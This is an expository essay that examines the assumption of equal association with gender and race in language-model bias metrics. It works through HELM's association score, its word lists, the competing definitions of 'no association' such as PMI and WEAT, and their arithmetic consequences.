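# Equal association with gender and race as the baseline for measuring bias in language models

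## The assumption and the score that contains it

Many tests for social bias in language models assume that an unbiased model would link a descriptor (a word that ascribes a quality to a person, such as "honourable", "lazy" or "clever") equally to women and men, and equally to each racial group. The tests count any departure from equality as bias. Researchers have used this baseline since at least 2019, first in English and later in other languages. The assumption is easy to overlook because it is usually built into a formula.

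### What a model learns from text

Given the opening of a sentence, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, picks one, and repeats the step until it has a text. Developers train the model by running an enormous body of human writing through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts that writing better. The model picks up regularities in how people write about women and men in the same way as it picks up spelling, without anyone typing in opinions. If writers put "he" near "mathematician" more often than "she", the model will tend to give "he" a higher probability than "she" near that word.

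In *McBE*, a benchmark for bias in Chinese, Lan, Su and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the stereotyping in language models to training text that isn't strictly filtered. They point to CogBank, a database of the qualities that people on the Chinese internet associate with things. Its three most frequent entries translate as combat, valiant and tenacious for "man", and beautiful, meticulous and thoughtful for "woman".

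In this field, an association is a measured link between a descriptor and a group. Researchers can look for it in the text a model writes, in the probabilities the model gives to sentences about different people, or in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so researchers can compute whether "honourable" is closer to "he" than to "she".

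Treating bias as association comes from psychology. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, takes from social science the view that bias is a difference in how strongly a concept is associated with each group. Its example is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair a concept with one group or another. The practical concern, for Lan and colleagues, is that models that associate men with programming and women with homemaking will reinforce those stereotypes in whatever people use the models for. Associations are also easy to measure, since counting words requires no human judges.

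### The score in HELM

The assumption is unusually explicit in HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and took seven kinds of measurement, including bias. They define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", a phrase borrowed from communication research. They distinguish this from fairness, which they define by differences in a model's accuracy between groups. A model that answered questions equally well about everybody but wrote "he" for every surgeon would be fair in their sense but still biased.

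The bias score is based on text that models wrote for the core tasks, such as summaries, and it uses two kinds of word list. One kind holds group words, which stand for a social group: "she" and "mother" for women, "he" and "uncle" for men, and lists of surnames for White, Hispanic and Asian people. The other kind holds the terms to test, with one list of professions and another of several hundred adjectives, such as "honorable". Both of these lists come from earlier work on word embeddings.

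The stereotypical association score for a single term, say "honorable", then comes out of four steps.

1. Keep only the outputs that contain the term.
2. In those outputs, count the group words for each group. Each one is a co-occurrence with the term.
3. Divide each group's count by the total, which turns the counts into shares.
4. Measure how far these observed shares lie from a reference distribution, meaning the shares that the test treats as unbiased.

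The distance in the last step is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

score = ½ × Σ |observed share of a group − reference share of that group|

The sum runs over the groups. Liang and colleagues use the uniform distribution as the reference, which gives each group an equal share, one half for each of two genders and one third for each of three racial groups. Averaging the scores of all the terms on a list gives one number for the model.

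Their own illustration uses four short outputs and the term "mathematician". In the first output a mathematician leaves his door open so that he can get back in, which makes two male words, "his" and "he". In the second a mathematician wins recognition for his achievements, one more male word. In the third, students wait for a mathematician who is preparing her lecture, one female word. The fourth is about a father, a son and a daughter playing soccer. It does not contain "mathematician", so it drops out. That leaves three male co-occurrences and one female, or shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and the formula gives

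½ × (|3/4 − 1/2| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 0.25.

HELM has a related score, demographic representation, which skips the first step and counts group words across all outputs. Including the soccer players brings the tally to five male words and two female words, for a score of 0.214. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) applies demographic representation to Meta's LLaMA-2. With 3,257 male words and 2,464 female words, the score is about 0.07, which the paper interprets as a slight bias toward men.

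The lowest possible value of either score is zero, and the highest depends on the number of groups. If every co-occurrence belongs to one gender, the shares are 1 and 0 and the score is 1/2. If every co-occurrence belongs to a single one of the three racial groups, the score is ½ × (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3), or 2/3. In general, the maximum for k groups is (k − 1)/k. A score of 0.5 is therefore the maximum for gender but only three quarters of the maximum for race, so comparing the two scores directly makes little sense.

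Several other features of the score follow from the arithmetic and matter to anyone interpreting it as a measure of bias.

The score counts words rather than people, so the man with the open door is counted twice. Counting each mathematician once would give two men and one woman and lower the score from 0.25 to 0.17. The count also ignores grammar, so an output in which an honourable man thanks his mother and his sister adds two words to the female count for "honorable", although the adjective describes neither woman.

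The score is also unsigned, so three female words and one male would have produced the same 0.25. Opposite leanings do not cancel in the average. A model that leans male on "honorable" and equally female on "gentle" scores as badly as one that leans male on both.

Chance alone can also raise the score. If a model chose every group word by the toss of a fair coin, four co-occurrences would split three to one or worse in 10 cases out of 16, and the average score would be about 0.19. With an odd number of co-occurrences, the score could not be zero. These figures shrink as the counts grow, but HELM's adjective list includes words such as "providential" and "dissolute", which seldom appear in news summaries. For rare descriptors like these, an even-handed model would usually score well above zero.

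Liang and colleagues warn that count-based measures can be brittle for a different reason. Writers specify a person's group when it is unexpected, so "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse", and counting group words overstates how often the nurses in a text are men. In their 2022 results, bias in the models' outputs was low on average and similar across models.

The formula requires a reference distribution, and they use the uniform one. They explain that this choice treats a model as unbiased if it mentions the groups at equal rates, and that their metrics allow other references. A different reference would give the same four sentences about mathematicians a different score. Much of this explanation is lost when other people use the metric. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* presents a low score as a sign of minimal bias, with the uniform reference already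 in the formula.

### Before and after HELM

The baseline predates HELM. In 2019 Sweeney and Najafian built a test around it for word embeddings in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. They trained a simple classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their embeddings alone. Then they fed it words for nationalities or religions, recorded the probability of negative sentiment it gave each, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. Their bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the result from what they call the "fair uniform distribution". HELM uses a different measure of distance, but both are zero only when every group has the same share.

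For nationalities, the score was 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with Word2Vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet. GloVe and Word2Vec were standard sets of embeddings at the time, while ConceptNet's makers had built theirs from a mixture of curated sources. The ranking matched earlier findings that ConceptNet was the least biased of the three, which is some evidence that the score measures something real.

Sweeney and Najafian also give a reason for equality, and it differs from anything in HELM. They argue that words for nationalities have no sentiment of their own, so it is unfair for some to attract more negative sentiment than others. In their test, the group words are neutral but the descriptors are negative by design. "Honorable" is not neutral either, if neutral means free of praise or blame. The baseline applies to it only if "neutral" means something else, roughly that the word's definition favours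 no group.

Software that companies can run on their own systems now includes HELM's score. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from the American health company CVS Health for checking a language model in a particular use. According to CVS Health's reference page for the relevant function, *langfair.metrics.stereotype.metrics.associations.StereotypicalAssociations*, the code is adapted from HELM's and measures how far associations diverge "from equal representation". Users can supply their own word lists, but by default the function tests adjectives and compares genders. The page lists no setting for the reference distribution, so the equal baseline, which was a choice in HELM, is fixed in the tool. A second toolkit, FairLangProc, implements the same score.

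Newer benchmarks have kept the ideal of equality while changing what has to be equal. In McBE, Lan and colleagues state their premise outright: "an unbiased model should not demonstrate a particular preference for any demographic group". One of their five tasks measures preference by probability. It takes a sentence with a blank, fills the blank with each of several words, and records how improbable the model finds each version. The ideal is zero variance, which means that the model finds all the versions equally likely. A formula converts the variance V into a mark out of 100:

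mark = 100 × e^(−1.81 × V)

A variance of zero gives a score of 100, a variance of 0.1 gives 83, and a variance of 1 gives 16. One test sentence is about a postgraduate who did not work hard because of his previous university, and the words for the blank range from "outstanding" to "low level". To score 100, the model must assign the same probability to an outstanding university as to a bad one as the reason he did not work hard. Lan and colleagues add that even a score of 100 would not guarantee an unbiased model, only a lower likelihood of obvious bias.

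*IndiCASA* (Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues, 2025) covers stereotypes in India, including those about caste. Models complete sentences, such as one about a family living in a luxurious mansion, and a second program sorts the completions into stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. For Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, a family in a cramped hut counts as a stereotype and a family in a mansion as an anti-stereotype. The ideal is an even split between the two categories. A model could reach that 50 per cent while writing about some castes far more often than others, so the ideal does not require an even split between groups.

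The bias score used by Santhosh G S and colleagues measures the same distance as HELM's, but on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than 0 to 1/2. Google's Gemma-2-9B produced the stereotype in 68.5 per cent of the gender items and so scored 37, which would be 0.185 on HELM's scale. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini produced it in 75 per cent of the disability items and scored 50. The researchers count any score above 50 as significant bias, and HELM's mathematician example, with its three-to-one ratio, would score exactly 50.

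*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) still treats an even split, a stereotype score near 50, as a sign of less bias. The models it tested scored close to 50, but they also answered the questions about as accurately as random guessing would, and a model that guesses has no preference to detect. The paper concludes that the scores are not a reliable measure of bias in the models.

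Stanford's later leaderboards moved away from the association score. Even the original leaderboard gave little prominence to "honorable". *helm frontend*, a copy of the results site, lists associations with professions under bias, but none with adjectives. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) cut the benchmark down to tests of capability. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) brought discrimination back but measured it with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. According to Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page, the test poses each question twice, once with too little information to answer it and once with enough. In the first case the right answer is that one cannot tell, and scoring that answer requires no reference distribution.

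The association score is unlikely to return to HELM's leaderboards. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since June 1, 2026, and they add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The code and existing results remain available, and the toolkits that copied the score still include it.

### What kind of claim is it?

None of these works argues for the baseline at length, and they do not seem to mean the same thing by it. HELM words it as a stipulation that a model counts as unbiased when it matches the uniform distribution. Sweeney and Najafian use a moral word, calling the uniform distribution fair. Santhosh G S and colleagues go further in treating the baseline as a moral standard. They grant that stereotypes usually mirror social norms and that human writing contains many more of them than of their opposites. A model that reproduced human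 writing faithfully would therefore miss the 50 per cent mark, but they still ask for balance on grounds of fairness.

Researchers may also assume equality because they lack the data for another baseline. A government can count how many nurses are women, but no census records how many honourable people are women or have the surname Garcia. The uniform distribution lets a researcher score several hundred adjectives without such data. Equality could therefore be a claim about how an unbiased model would behave, a moral ideal that models ought to meet whatever the facts are, or a convenience for researchers who need a number to subtract.

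## Which words count as neutral and which words stand for a group

The equal-association baseline applies only to neutral descriptors, since hardly anyone would fault a model for linking "maternal" to women. Whoever builds a test must decide which descriptors are neutral and which words stand for women, men or a racial group. Both decisions affect the score and are partly matters of judgement.

### Four senses of "neutral"

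An adjective can be neutral between women and men in at least four ways:

- In dictionary meaning, if its definition mentions neither gender. "Honest" passes and "maternal" fails.
- In grammar, if its form stays the same whatever it describes. Nearly all English adjectives pass, but Spanish "honesto" becomes "honesta" with a feminine noun.
- In connotation, if people who hear the word do not think of one gender more than the other.
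- In actual use, if people apply it to women and men equally often.

A test for stereotypes has to choose its neutral words by dictionary meaning. If the words had to be neutral in actual use, a model could pass by copying the word use in its training text. Requiring neutral connotations would exclude words like "gentle" and "aggressive", which the test should include.

### Drawing the line by definition

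Later tests took much of their vocabulary from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues set out to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings. They call a word gender-specific if its definition ties it to a gender, as with "brother" or "businesswoman", and gender-neutral otherwise. In their view, it suggests bias if "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", but not if it is merely close to "woman", since nurses are human and the word is also fairly close to "man". They therefore require each neutral word to be equally far from both members of every gendered pair, such as "she" and "he". The distance can vary from pair to pair. For example, "babysit" must be as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather", but it may be closer to both than to "gal" and "guy".

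To enforce the rule, they subtract the embeddings within ten such pairs and find the direction, g, that best captures the differences. They remove from each neutral word whatever part of its embedding lies along g. Then they adjust every gendered pair until its two members differ only along g:

woman = s + a × g  and  man = s − a × g

The vector s is the part the two words share, and a is a number. A neutral word no longer has any component along g, so it is equally similar to both words, and that similarity depends only on s.

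Because few words are gender-specific, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed those and treated the rest as neutral. They began with 26,377 common words and searched a dictionary database for definitions containing "female", "husband" or any of a dozen similar terms. They checked the matches by hand and, when in doubt, called a word neutral. That left 218 gender-specific words. A classifier trained on them found several thousand more in a larger vocabulary.

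"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" acknowledges that the choice of gender-specific words is subjective and should suit the application. Its list includes "beard" and "estrogen", although the paper notes that some women have beards and that men have a little estrogen. The list omits "rabbi", and the paper mentions that some congregations recognise female rabbis. "Macho" is classed as gender-specific but "manly" as neutral, so the corrected embedding produces the odd analogy "she is to manly as he is to macho", which four out of ten raters accepted as appropriate.

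Closeness to "she" or "he" could not have separated words gendered by definition from words gendered by stereotype. It predicted the gender of 92 per cent of the words that crowd workers considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 89 per cent of those they considered gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Other parts of the embedding do contain some information about the distinction, since the classifier separated gender-specific from neutral words with a balanced accuracy of 95 per cent, but people still had to supply the examples.

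### HELM's descriptors

The word lists in HELM (Liang and colleagues) go back to Bolukbasi and colleagues and to *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018), which calls its adjectives and occupations "neutral words". HELM's list of about 420 adjectives includes "honorable", but also "maternal", "paternal", "manly", "boyish", "effeminate" and "masculine" (though not "feminine"). Its list of roughly 290 professions includes "dad", "nun" and "actress". At least 14 of the professions are among the 218 words that Bolukbasi and colleagues set aside as gender-specific.

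A model that uses "nun" correctly tends to surround it with female words. If it uses no male words nearby, "nun" gets the maximum score of 0.5. If the 14 gendered professions all score 0.5 and every other profession scores zero, the average is 14 × 0.5 / 290, or about 0.024. The same calculation for the six gendered adjectives gives 0.007. Because the score is unsigned, "maternal" and "paternal" both raise the average.

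These amounts are small, but they hold only if every word on the list appears. A word that never co-occurs with a group word has no shares, so a program has to skip it or give it an arbitrary value. If a model's summaries contain only 20 of the professions, and three of those are "nun", "actress" and "businessman", the floor rises to 0.075. The model could get below that by calling actresses actors, or by mentioning men more often when it writes about nuns, but neither change would make it less biased in any sense that matters.

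The definition of "oppressed" mentions no group, so the word passes the dictionary test, but some groups have been oppressed more than others. A model that wrote accurately about the past could therefore score badly on it. Words such as "dry", "narrow" and "knowledge" seldom describe people, yet a report on a dry summer that mentions a farmer and his sons adds two male words to the count for "dry".

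### What people hear and what they write

In *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny*, Bem (1974) asked 100 Stanford undergraduates to rate how desirable about 400 characteristics were in American society, either for a man or for a woman. A trait could count as neutral only if neither male nor female judges rated it significantly more desirable for one sex than for the other. Her final inventory has 20 masculine, 20 feminine and 20 neutral items. HELM's adjectives include 26 of these 60, but 17 of the 26 aren't neutral by Bem's standard because they come from the masculine or feminine lists, such as "assertive", "ambitious", "gentle" and "shy".

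In 1975 another pair of American psychologists published an experiment on 50 male and 50 female college students. It used the Adjective Check List, a standard set of 300 words for describing people. At least three quarters of the men and of the women agreed that 33 of the adjectives were male and 30 were female. With the threshold at 60 per cent, the figures were 98 and 83, which together make up well over half the list. In a later survey, described by Williams and colleagues, students in 25 countries said which gender people in their culture associated with each of the same 300 adjectives. Their answers showed stereotypes that the cultures shared.

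Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, found a related pattern in 37 million noun-adjective pairs from 3.5 million digitised books. Software had already parsed each sentence, so they knew which noun an adjective described, which HELM's count doesn't identify. They estimated how strongly each adjective was associated with male or female nouns, after allowing for how common it was overall. "Honorable" was a typical positive adjective for men, and "hysterical" was a typical negative one for women.

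Their estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the 63 adjectives on which the 1975 students agreed most, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Against later ratings of all 300 adjectives, the correlation fell to 0.33, and the estimates and ratings gave the same gender for 64 per cent of the words. Some fall was likely because the 63 were the clearest cases, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to HELM's long list, which includes many less obvious words.

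A word can also connote one gender but be used mostly for the other. Raters judged "effeminate" to be highly feminine, but in the books it describes only men, since people don't need to remark on femininity in a woman. "Loyal" is on Bem's feminine list and is also among the positive adjectives that Hoyle and colleagues found most typical of men. A single score for "loyal" cannot reflect both facts, and a test designer who replaced dictionary meaning with human ratings would have to specify who gave the ratings and in which decade.

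### Adjectives that change with gender

The dictionary test works tolerably in English partly because English adjectives, unlike those in many other languages, have no gendered endings. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only English and left languages with grammatical gender for later research.

A noun's grammatical gender need not match the gender of the person it refers to. In the Spanish sentence "Juan es una persona honesta" ("Juan is an honest person"), the adjective is feminine because it agrees with "persona", even though Juan is a man. The masculine plural "honestos" also covers mixed groups. A program that counted every "honesta" as a reference to a woman and every "honestos" as a reference to men only would often be wrong.

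A Spanish version of HELM that listed only the dictionary form "honesto" would find it mostly near male words, even if the model had no stereotype about honesty. Counting all four forms ("honesto", "honesta" and their plurals) as one descriptor would largely solve this. Embeddings are harder to fix because each form has its own vector. Forcing "honesta" to be equally far from "él" (he) and "ella" (she) would erase a rule of grammar. It might be more sensible to require "honesto" to be as close to "él" as "honesta" is to "ella", which preserves the grammar and still treats honesty as belonging to neither gender. "Inteligente" has one form for both genders and could keep the English rule of equal distance from both pronouns, so one test would need two definitions of equality.

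### Hard cases

"Honourable" describes character, but it is also a form of address. Members of the British House of Commons call one another "the honourable lady" or "the honourable gentleman" without ascribing integrity to anyone. How often a model uses the word for women will depend largely on how many women sit in Parliament and how often they come up in the debates it was trained on. Most of this would not show up in HELM's results, but only because its list uses the American spelling and its group words include neither "lady" nor "gentleman". The American spelling has a similar problem, since judges and officials have "the Honorable" before their names. Titles may also explain part of the male lean that Hoyle and colleagues found for "honorable", because their nouns include "lord" and "lady".

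"Pregnant" almost always describes women, and Hoyle and colleagues consider this benign, since women bear children. The dictionary test handles the word badly because pregnancy can be defined without mentioning women. "Pregnant" is also missing from the 218 gender-specific words, although "womb", "maternity" and "menopause" are included. Since all other words count as neutral, an unbiased embedding would have to place "pregnant" as close to "he" as to "she". This problem doesn't arise in HELM because its list omits the word.

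The baseline makes more sense for "hysterical". The word comes from the Greek for "womb", and doctors once diagnosed hysteria chiefly in women, but today's meaning, roughly "uncontrollably emotional", can apply to anyone. A model that applies it only to women seems to have inherited the kind of stereotype the test is meant to detect. But "hysterical" can also mean "very funny", which complicates the test. The embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied produced the analogy "she is to hysterical as he is to comical", and only two of ten raters saw a stereotype in it.

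Calling a Black American "articulate" is a compliment, but it may imply surprise that the person speaks well. That implication would remain even if a model used the word equally often for every group. If the model used it more often for Black people, counting would show a favourable association. HELM tests "articulate" but could not detect either pattern, because it has no list of words for Black people.

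### Words that stand for a race

For race, HELM uses surnames as group words, with 20 for White people (such as "Harris" and "Williams"), 20 for Asian people (such as "Chen" and "Singh"), and 16 for Hispanic people (such as "Garcia" and "Lopez"). Because the Hispanic list is shorter, a model that used all 56 names equally often would produce shares of 20/56, 20/56 and 16/56 and score about 0.05 instead of zero.

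HELM reuses surname lists from Garg and colleagues, who made no Black list because too many common surnames in the United States belong to both Black and White people for their method to work. As a result, HELM counts many Black people under another group. For example, an article about the tennis player Serena Williams adds to the White total every time it uses her surname. A low racial score from HELM is therefore no evidence about how a model describes Black people, and the White share it reports includes mentions of Black people.

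Surnames are also unreliable markers of a group. "Taylor", "Scott" and "Martin" are first names too, and "Hong" is on the Asian list, so a program that matches one word at a time will count the "Hong" in "Hong Kong" as an Asian person. Most texts about Asian or Hispanic people contain none of the listed names.

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) used another method in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, which included Black people among the 14 groups studied. HELM uses first names as well as surnames in its separate fairness tests, which swap names to see whether a model's accuracy changes. Liang and colleagues caution that the link between a name and a group shifts with culture, migration and politics.

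### Words that stand for a gender

HELM's gender lists have 20 words each, half of them for relatives such as sisters and uncles. But they leave out "wife" and "husband", which can change a result. In the sentence "The honorable judge thanked his wife," HELM counts one male word, "his", and no female word, so the score for "honorable" is 0.5. If the lists included "wife" and "husband", the sentence would have one word for each gender and the score would be zero. The published female list also seems to contain a mistake. It has "femen" where the male list has "males", so "females" isn't counted.

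Embedding tests are sensitive in the same way. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, applied four published measures of gender bias to 320 professions, using ten gendered word pairs one at a time. By one measure, "surgeon" leaned male when the pair was "she" and "he", and female when it was "woman" and "man". Two of the measures gave identical results in this setting. With these two and a third that has a similar formula, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. With the fourth, under 15 per cent did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the pairs ranged from 0.29 to 0.45.

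The cause is partly geometric. Three of the four measures subtract one member of a pair from the other and check on which side of the resulting direction a word falls. The ten directions are about 60 degrees apart on average, so a word near the middle can easily change sides from one pair to another. The directions would all be the same if the pairs differed only in gender, but "Mary" and "John" differ in other ways too, and "gal" and "guy" have a tone of their own.

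Zhang and colleagues also varied the descriptor. With "she" and "he" as the pair, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female, although there is no reason to think the stereotype reverses in the plural. They then checked the measures against 58 words derived from Bem's masculine and feminine traits. With "woman" and "man", the measures matched Bem's classification barely better than chance. The match was closest with "mother" and "father", at about 0.45, perhaps because people mention traits such as tenderness more often when writing about parents.

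These experiments used one set of embeddings from 2013 and tested one pair at a time, and Zhang and colleagues do not argue that embeddings are free of bias. Averaging over ten pairs or twenty words makes a score less dependent on any one of them. But when a descriptor leans only slightly toward one gender, the choice of group words can determine which gender appears favoured. A study that publishes a single result for "honorable" would be more convincing if it repeated the test with several lists of group words and reported how often the favoured gender changed.

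## What zero association can mean

A test needs a definition of "no association" as well as word lists. Researchers use at least four definitions, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) list three of the four among several possible standards of fairness. They do not choose one, because they think the right standard depends on people's values and changes over time.

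### Four conditions

In the formulas below, w is a descriptor such as "honourable", g₁ and g₂ are two groups such as men and women, and P(x | y) is the probability of x given y.

1. Equal shares: P(g₁ | w) = P(g₂ | w). When "honourable" occurs, it is as likely to occur with a man as with a woman.
2. Independence: P(w, g) = P(w) × P(g) for every group g. Knowing that a mention refers to a woman does not change the probability of "honourable".
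3. Equal similarity: mean cos(w, a₁) = mean cos(w, a₂), where a₁ runs over the group words for g₁ and a₂ over those for g₂. The embedding of "honourable" is on average as similar to the words for men as to the words for women. The cosine, written cos, is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.
4. Swap invariance: P(w | c, g₁) = P(w | c, g₂), where c is the rest of the sentence. If "man" becomes "woman" in "The man was known for being", the probability that "honourable" comes next stays the same.

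HELM's association score is zero when the shares are equal. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) presents a method for removing stereotypes from language models. It also requires a concept, such as violence, to be associated equally with each group, religious or otherwise.

Researchers usually test for independence with pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Church and Hanks introduced as a measure of word association in 1990:

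PMI(w, g) = log [ P(w, g) / (P(w) × P(g)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a descriptor and a group occur together and how often they would do so by chance. It is zero when the two frequencies are equal, positive when the pair is more common than chance predicts, and negative when it is rarer. In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) applied PMI to Caribbean newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. They write that in an ideal unbiased world, words such as "honourable" would have a PMI of about zero "for all gender and racial identities". They also use a test based on embeddings, for which they define an unbiased result as equal similarity, but they do not discuss whether the two ideals agree.

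### Seven thousand men and three thousand women

Suppose a text mentions men 7,000 times and women 3,000 times, and "honourable" describes the person in 100 of these 10,000 mentions. The table compares two ways of dividing the 100 uses between men and women. PMI uses natural logarithms.

| | 70 men, 30 women | 50 men, 50 women |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of "honourable" (men, women) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 |
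| Rate per mention (men, women) | 1%, 1% | 0.71%, 1.67% |
| PMI (men, women) | 0, 0 | −0.34, 0.51 |
| HELM-style score | 0.2 | 0 |

With the 70–30 division, the writer is equally likely to call a man or a woman honourable, so independence holds, but the shares are unequal. With the 50–50 division, the shares are equal, but the writer calls women honourable at 2.33 times the rate for men. A researcher using HELM's formula would find bias only in the 70–30 text, and one using PMI would find it only in the 50–50 text.

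The general relation follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(men | w) / P(women | w) = [ P(w | men) / P(w | women) ] × [ P(men) / P(women) ]

The ratio of the shares equals the ratio of the rates multiplied by the ratio of the mentions. If a text mentions men and women equally often, the ratio of the mentions is 1, and equal shares and independence are equivalent. Otherwise, no descriptor that occurs in the text can satisfy both.

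Real texts can be more lopsided than this example. Borenstein and colleagues found 387,292 male and 78,821 female people or characters in the newspapers they studied, almost five men for every woman. If those newspapers had used "honourable" at the same rate for both, 83 per cent of its uses would have described men, and HELM's formula would have given a score of 0.33 out of a possible 0.5.

Equal shares therefore depends on both how often a text mentions women and how it describes them. To equalise the shares of every descriptor without mentioning more women, the writer of the 7,000/3,000 text would have to attach 2.33 times as many descriptors to each mention of a woman as to each mention of a man. Independence concerns only the description, so a model that hardly ever mentions women can pass. A researcher who uses independence needs a separate count of mentions to notice this.

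Researchers often subtract one group's PMI from another's. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that this leaves only the logarithm of the ratio of the rates:

PMI(w, women) − PMI(w, men) = log [ P(w | women) / P(w | men) ]

In the English Wikipedia of 2014, the difference for "nurse" was 1.32, which means that a female word was 3.73 times as likely as a male word to have "nurse" near it. The text did not necessarily contain 3.73 times as many female nurses as male ones. If Wikipedia had 7,000 male words for every 3,000 female words, only about 62 per cent of the gendered words near "nurse" would be female.

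A researcher could also subtract the rates instead of dividing them, which would give zero in the same cases but could rank the departures from zero differently. A word used for 1 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women has a ratio of 2 and a difference of 0.5 percentage points. A word used for 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women has a lower ratio, 1.33, but a larger difference, 5 percentage points. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) ranked the labels that an image classifier gave to photographs by how much more they were associated with "man" or "woman". They tried several measures of association, and two of these shared only 7 of their top 100 labels.

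### When one condition implies another

Swap invariance can hold in every sentence while independence fails in the text as a whole. For example, a writer might use "honourable" in 1.8 per cent of mentions of people in political reports and 0.2 per cent of mentions elsewhere, regardless of gender, so that changing a person's gender in any one sentence would not affect the description. If the writer mentions men 3,500 times in political reports and 3,500 times elsewhere, but women 500 times in political reports and 2,500 times elsewhere, "honourable" appears in 70 mentions of men (1 per cent) and 14 mentions of women (0.47 per cent). The gap arises because a smaller share of the mentions of women are in political reports, where the word is more common.

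Conversely, a model might give "honourable" a higher probability for men in sentences about politics and for women in sentences about charity. If the two differences cancelled out, the word would be independent of gender overall, even though swapping the gender would change its probability in both kinds of sentence. Swap invariance guarantees independence only if the groups appear in the same kinds of sentence equally often.

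Equal similarity is less closely connected to the other three because researchers compute it from embeddings rather than from counts or probabilities. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, examine the simplest case, with one word for each group. They assume that the embeddings exactly reproduce the PMI values in the training text. Under this assumption, if "honourable" has the same PMI with "man" as with "woman", its embedding has the same inner product with both. The inner product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors, so the cosines can still differ if the vectors for "man" and "woman" have different lengths. A word vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose both inner products are 2, the vector for "honourable" has length 1, and the vectors for the two group words have lengths 5 and 4. The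 cosines are then 0.4 and 0.5, so "honourable" seems closer to one gender even though its PMI with both words is the same.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that equal PMI gives equal similarity only when the two group words are equally common. They add that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, since pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most training texts. It could matter more for race, where surnames from a small minority may be much rarer than the names they are compared with.

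Embeddings also reflect indirect connections, so two words that never appear together can have similar embeddings because they appear near the same other words. "Honourable" could become similar to "he" if both often occurred near "colonel", even in a text where "honourable" was independent of "he". Valentini and colleagues consider this a drawback when a researcher wants to know where a bias came from, but an advantage when direct co-occurrences are scarce.

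### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known test based on similarity is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology and used it to look for human biases in ordinary web text. One of their tests measures whether male names are more closely connected with careers, and female names with family.

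1. Take two lists of targets, here eight male names (such as John and Paul) and eight female names (such as Amy and Joan). Take two lists of attributes, here eight career words (such as "salary" and "office") and eight family words (such as "home" and "wedding").
2. For each name, compute its average cosine similarity to the career words and subtract its average cosine similarity to the family words. This gives the name's association, s.
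3. Average s over the male names, average it over the female names, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Divide the result by the standard deviation of s across all 16 names. This gives the effect size, which can range from −2 to 2.
5. To see whether chance could explain the difference, divide the 16 names into two groups of eight in every possible way and repeat the comparison. The p-value is the proportion of divisions that produce a larger difference than the real one.

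"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" (2017) reports tests of GloVe embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. Male names were more closely associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001. Another test compared names common among white and Black Americans with pleasant words, such as "honest", "loyal" and "gentle", and unpleasant words. The names common among white Americans were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41.

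An effect size of zero means that the male and female names have the same average difference between their similarity to the career words and their similarity to the family words. Any single word can still be more similar to one gender's names. Suppose the male names have an average similarity of 0.30 to the career words and 0.20 to the family words, and the female names have averages of 0.25 and 0.15. The association s averages 0.10 for both, so the effect size is zero, although the male names are closer to both lists. To test "honourable" by itself, a researcher would compare its average similarity to the male words with its average similarity to the female words, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues do for occupations in a variant of their test. A score of zero in that variant means that the two averages are equal.

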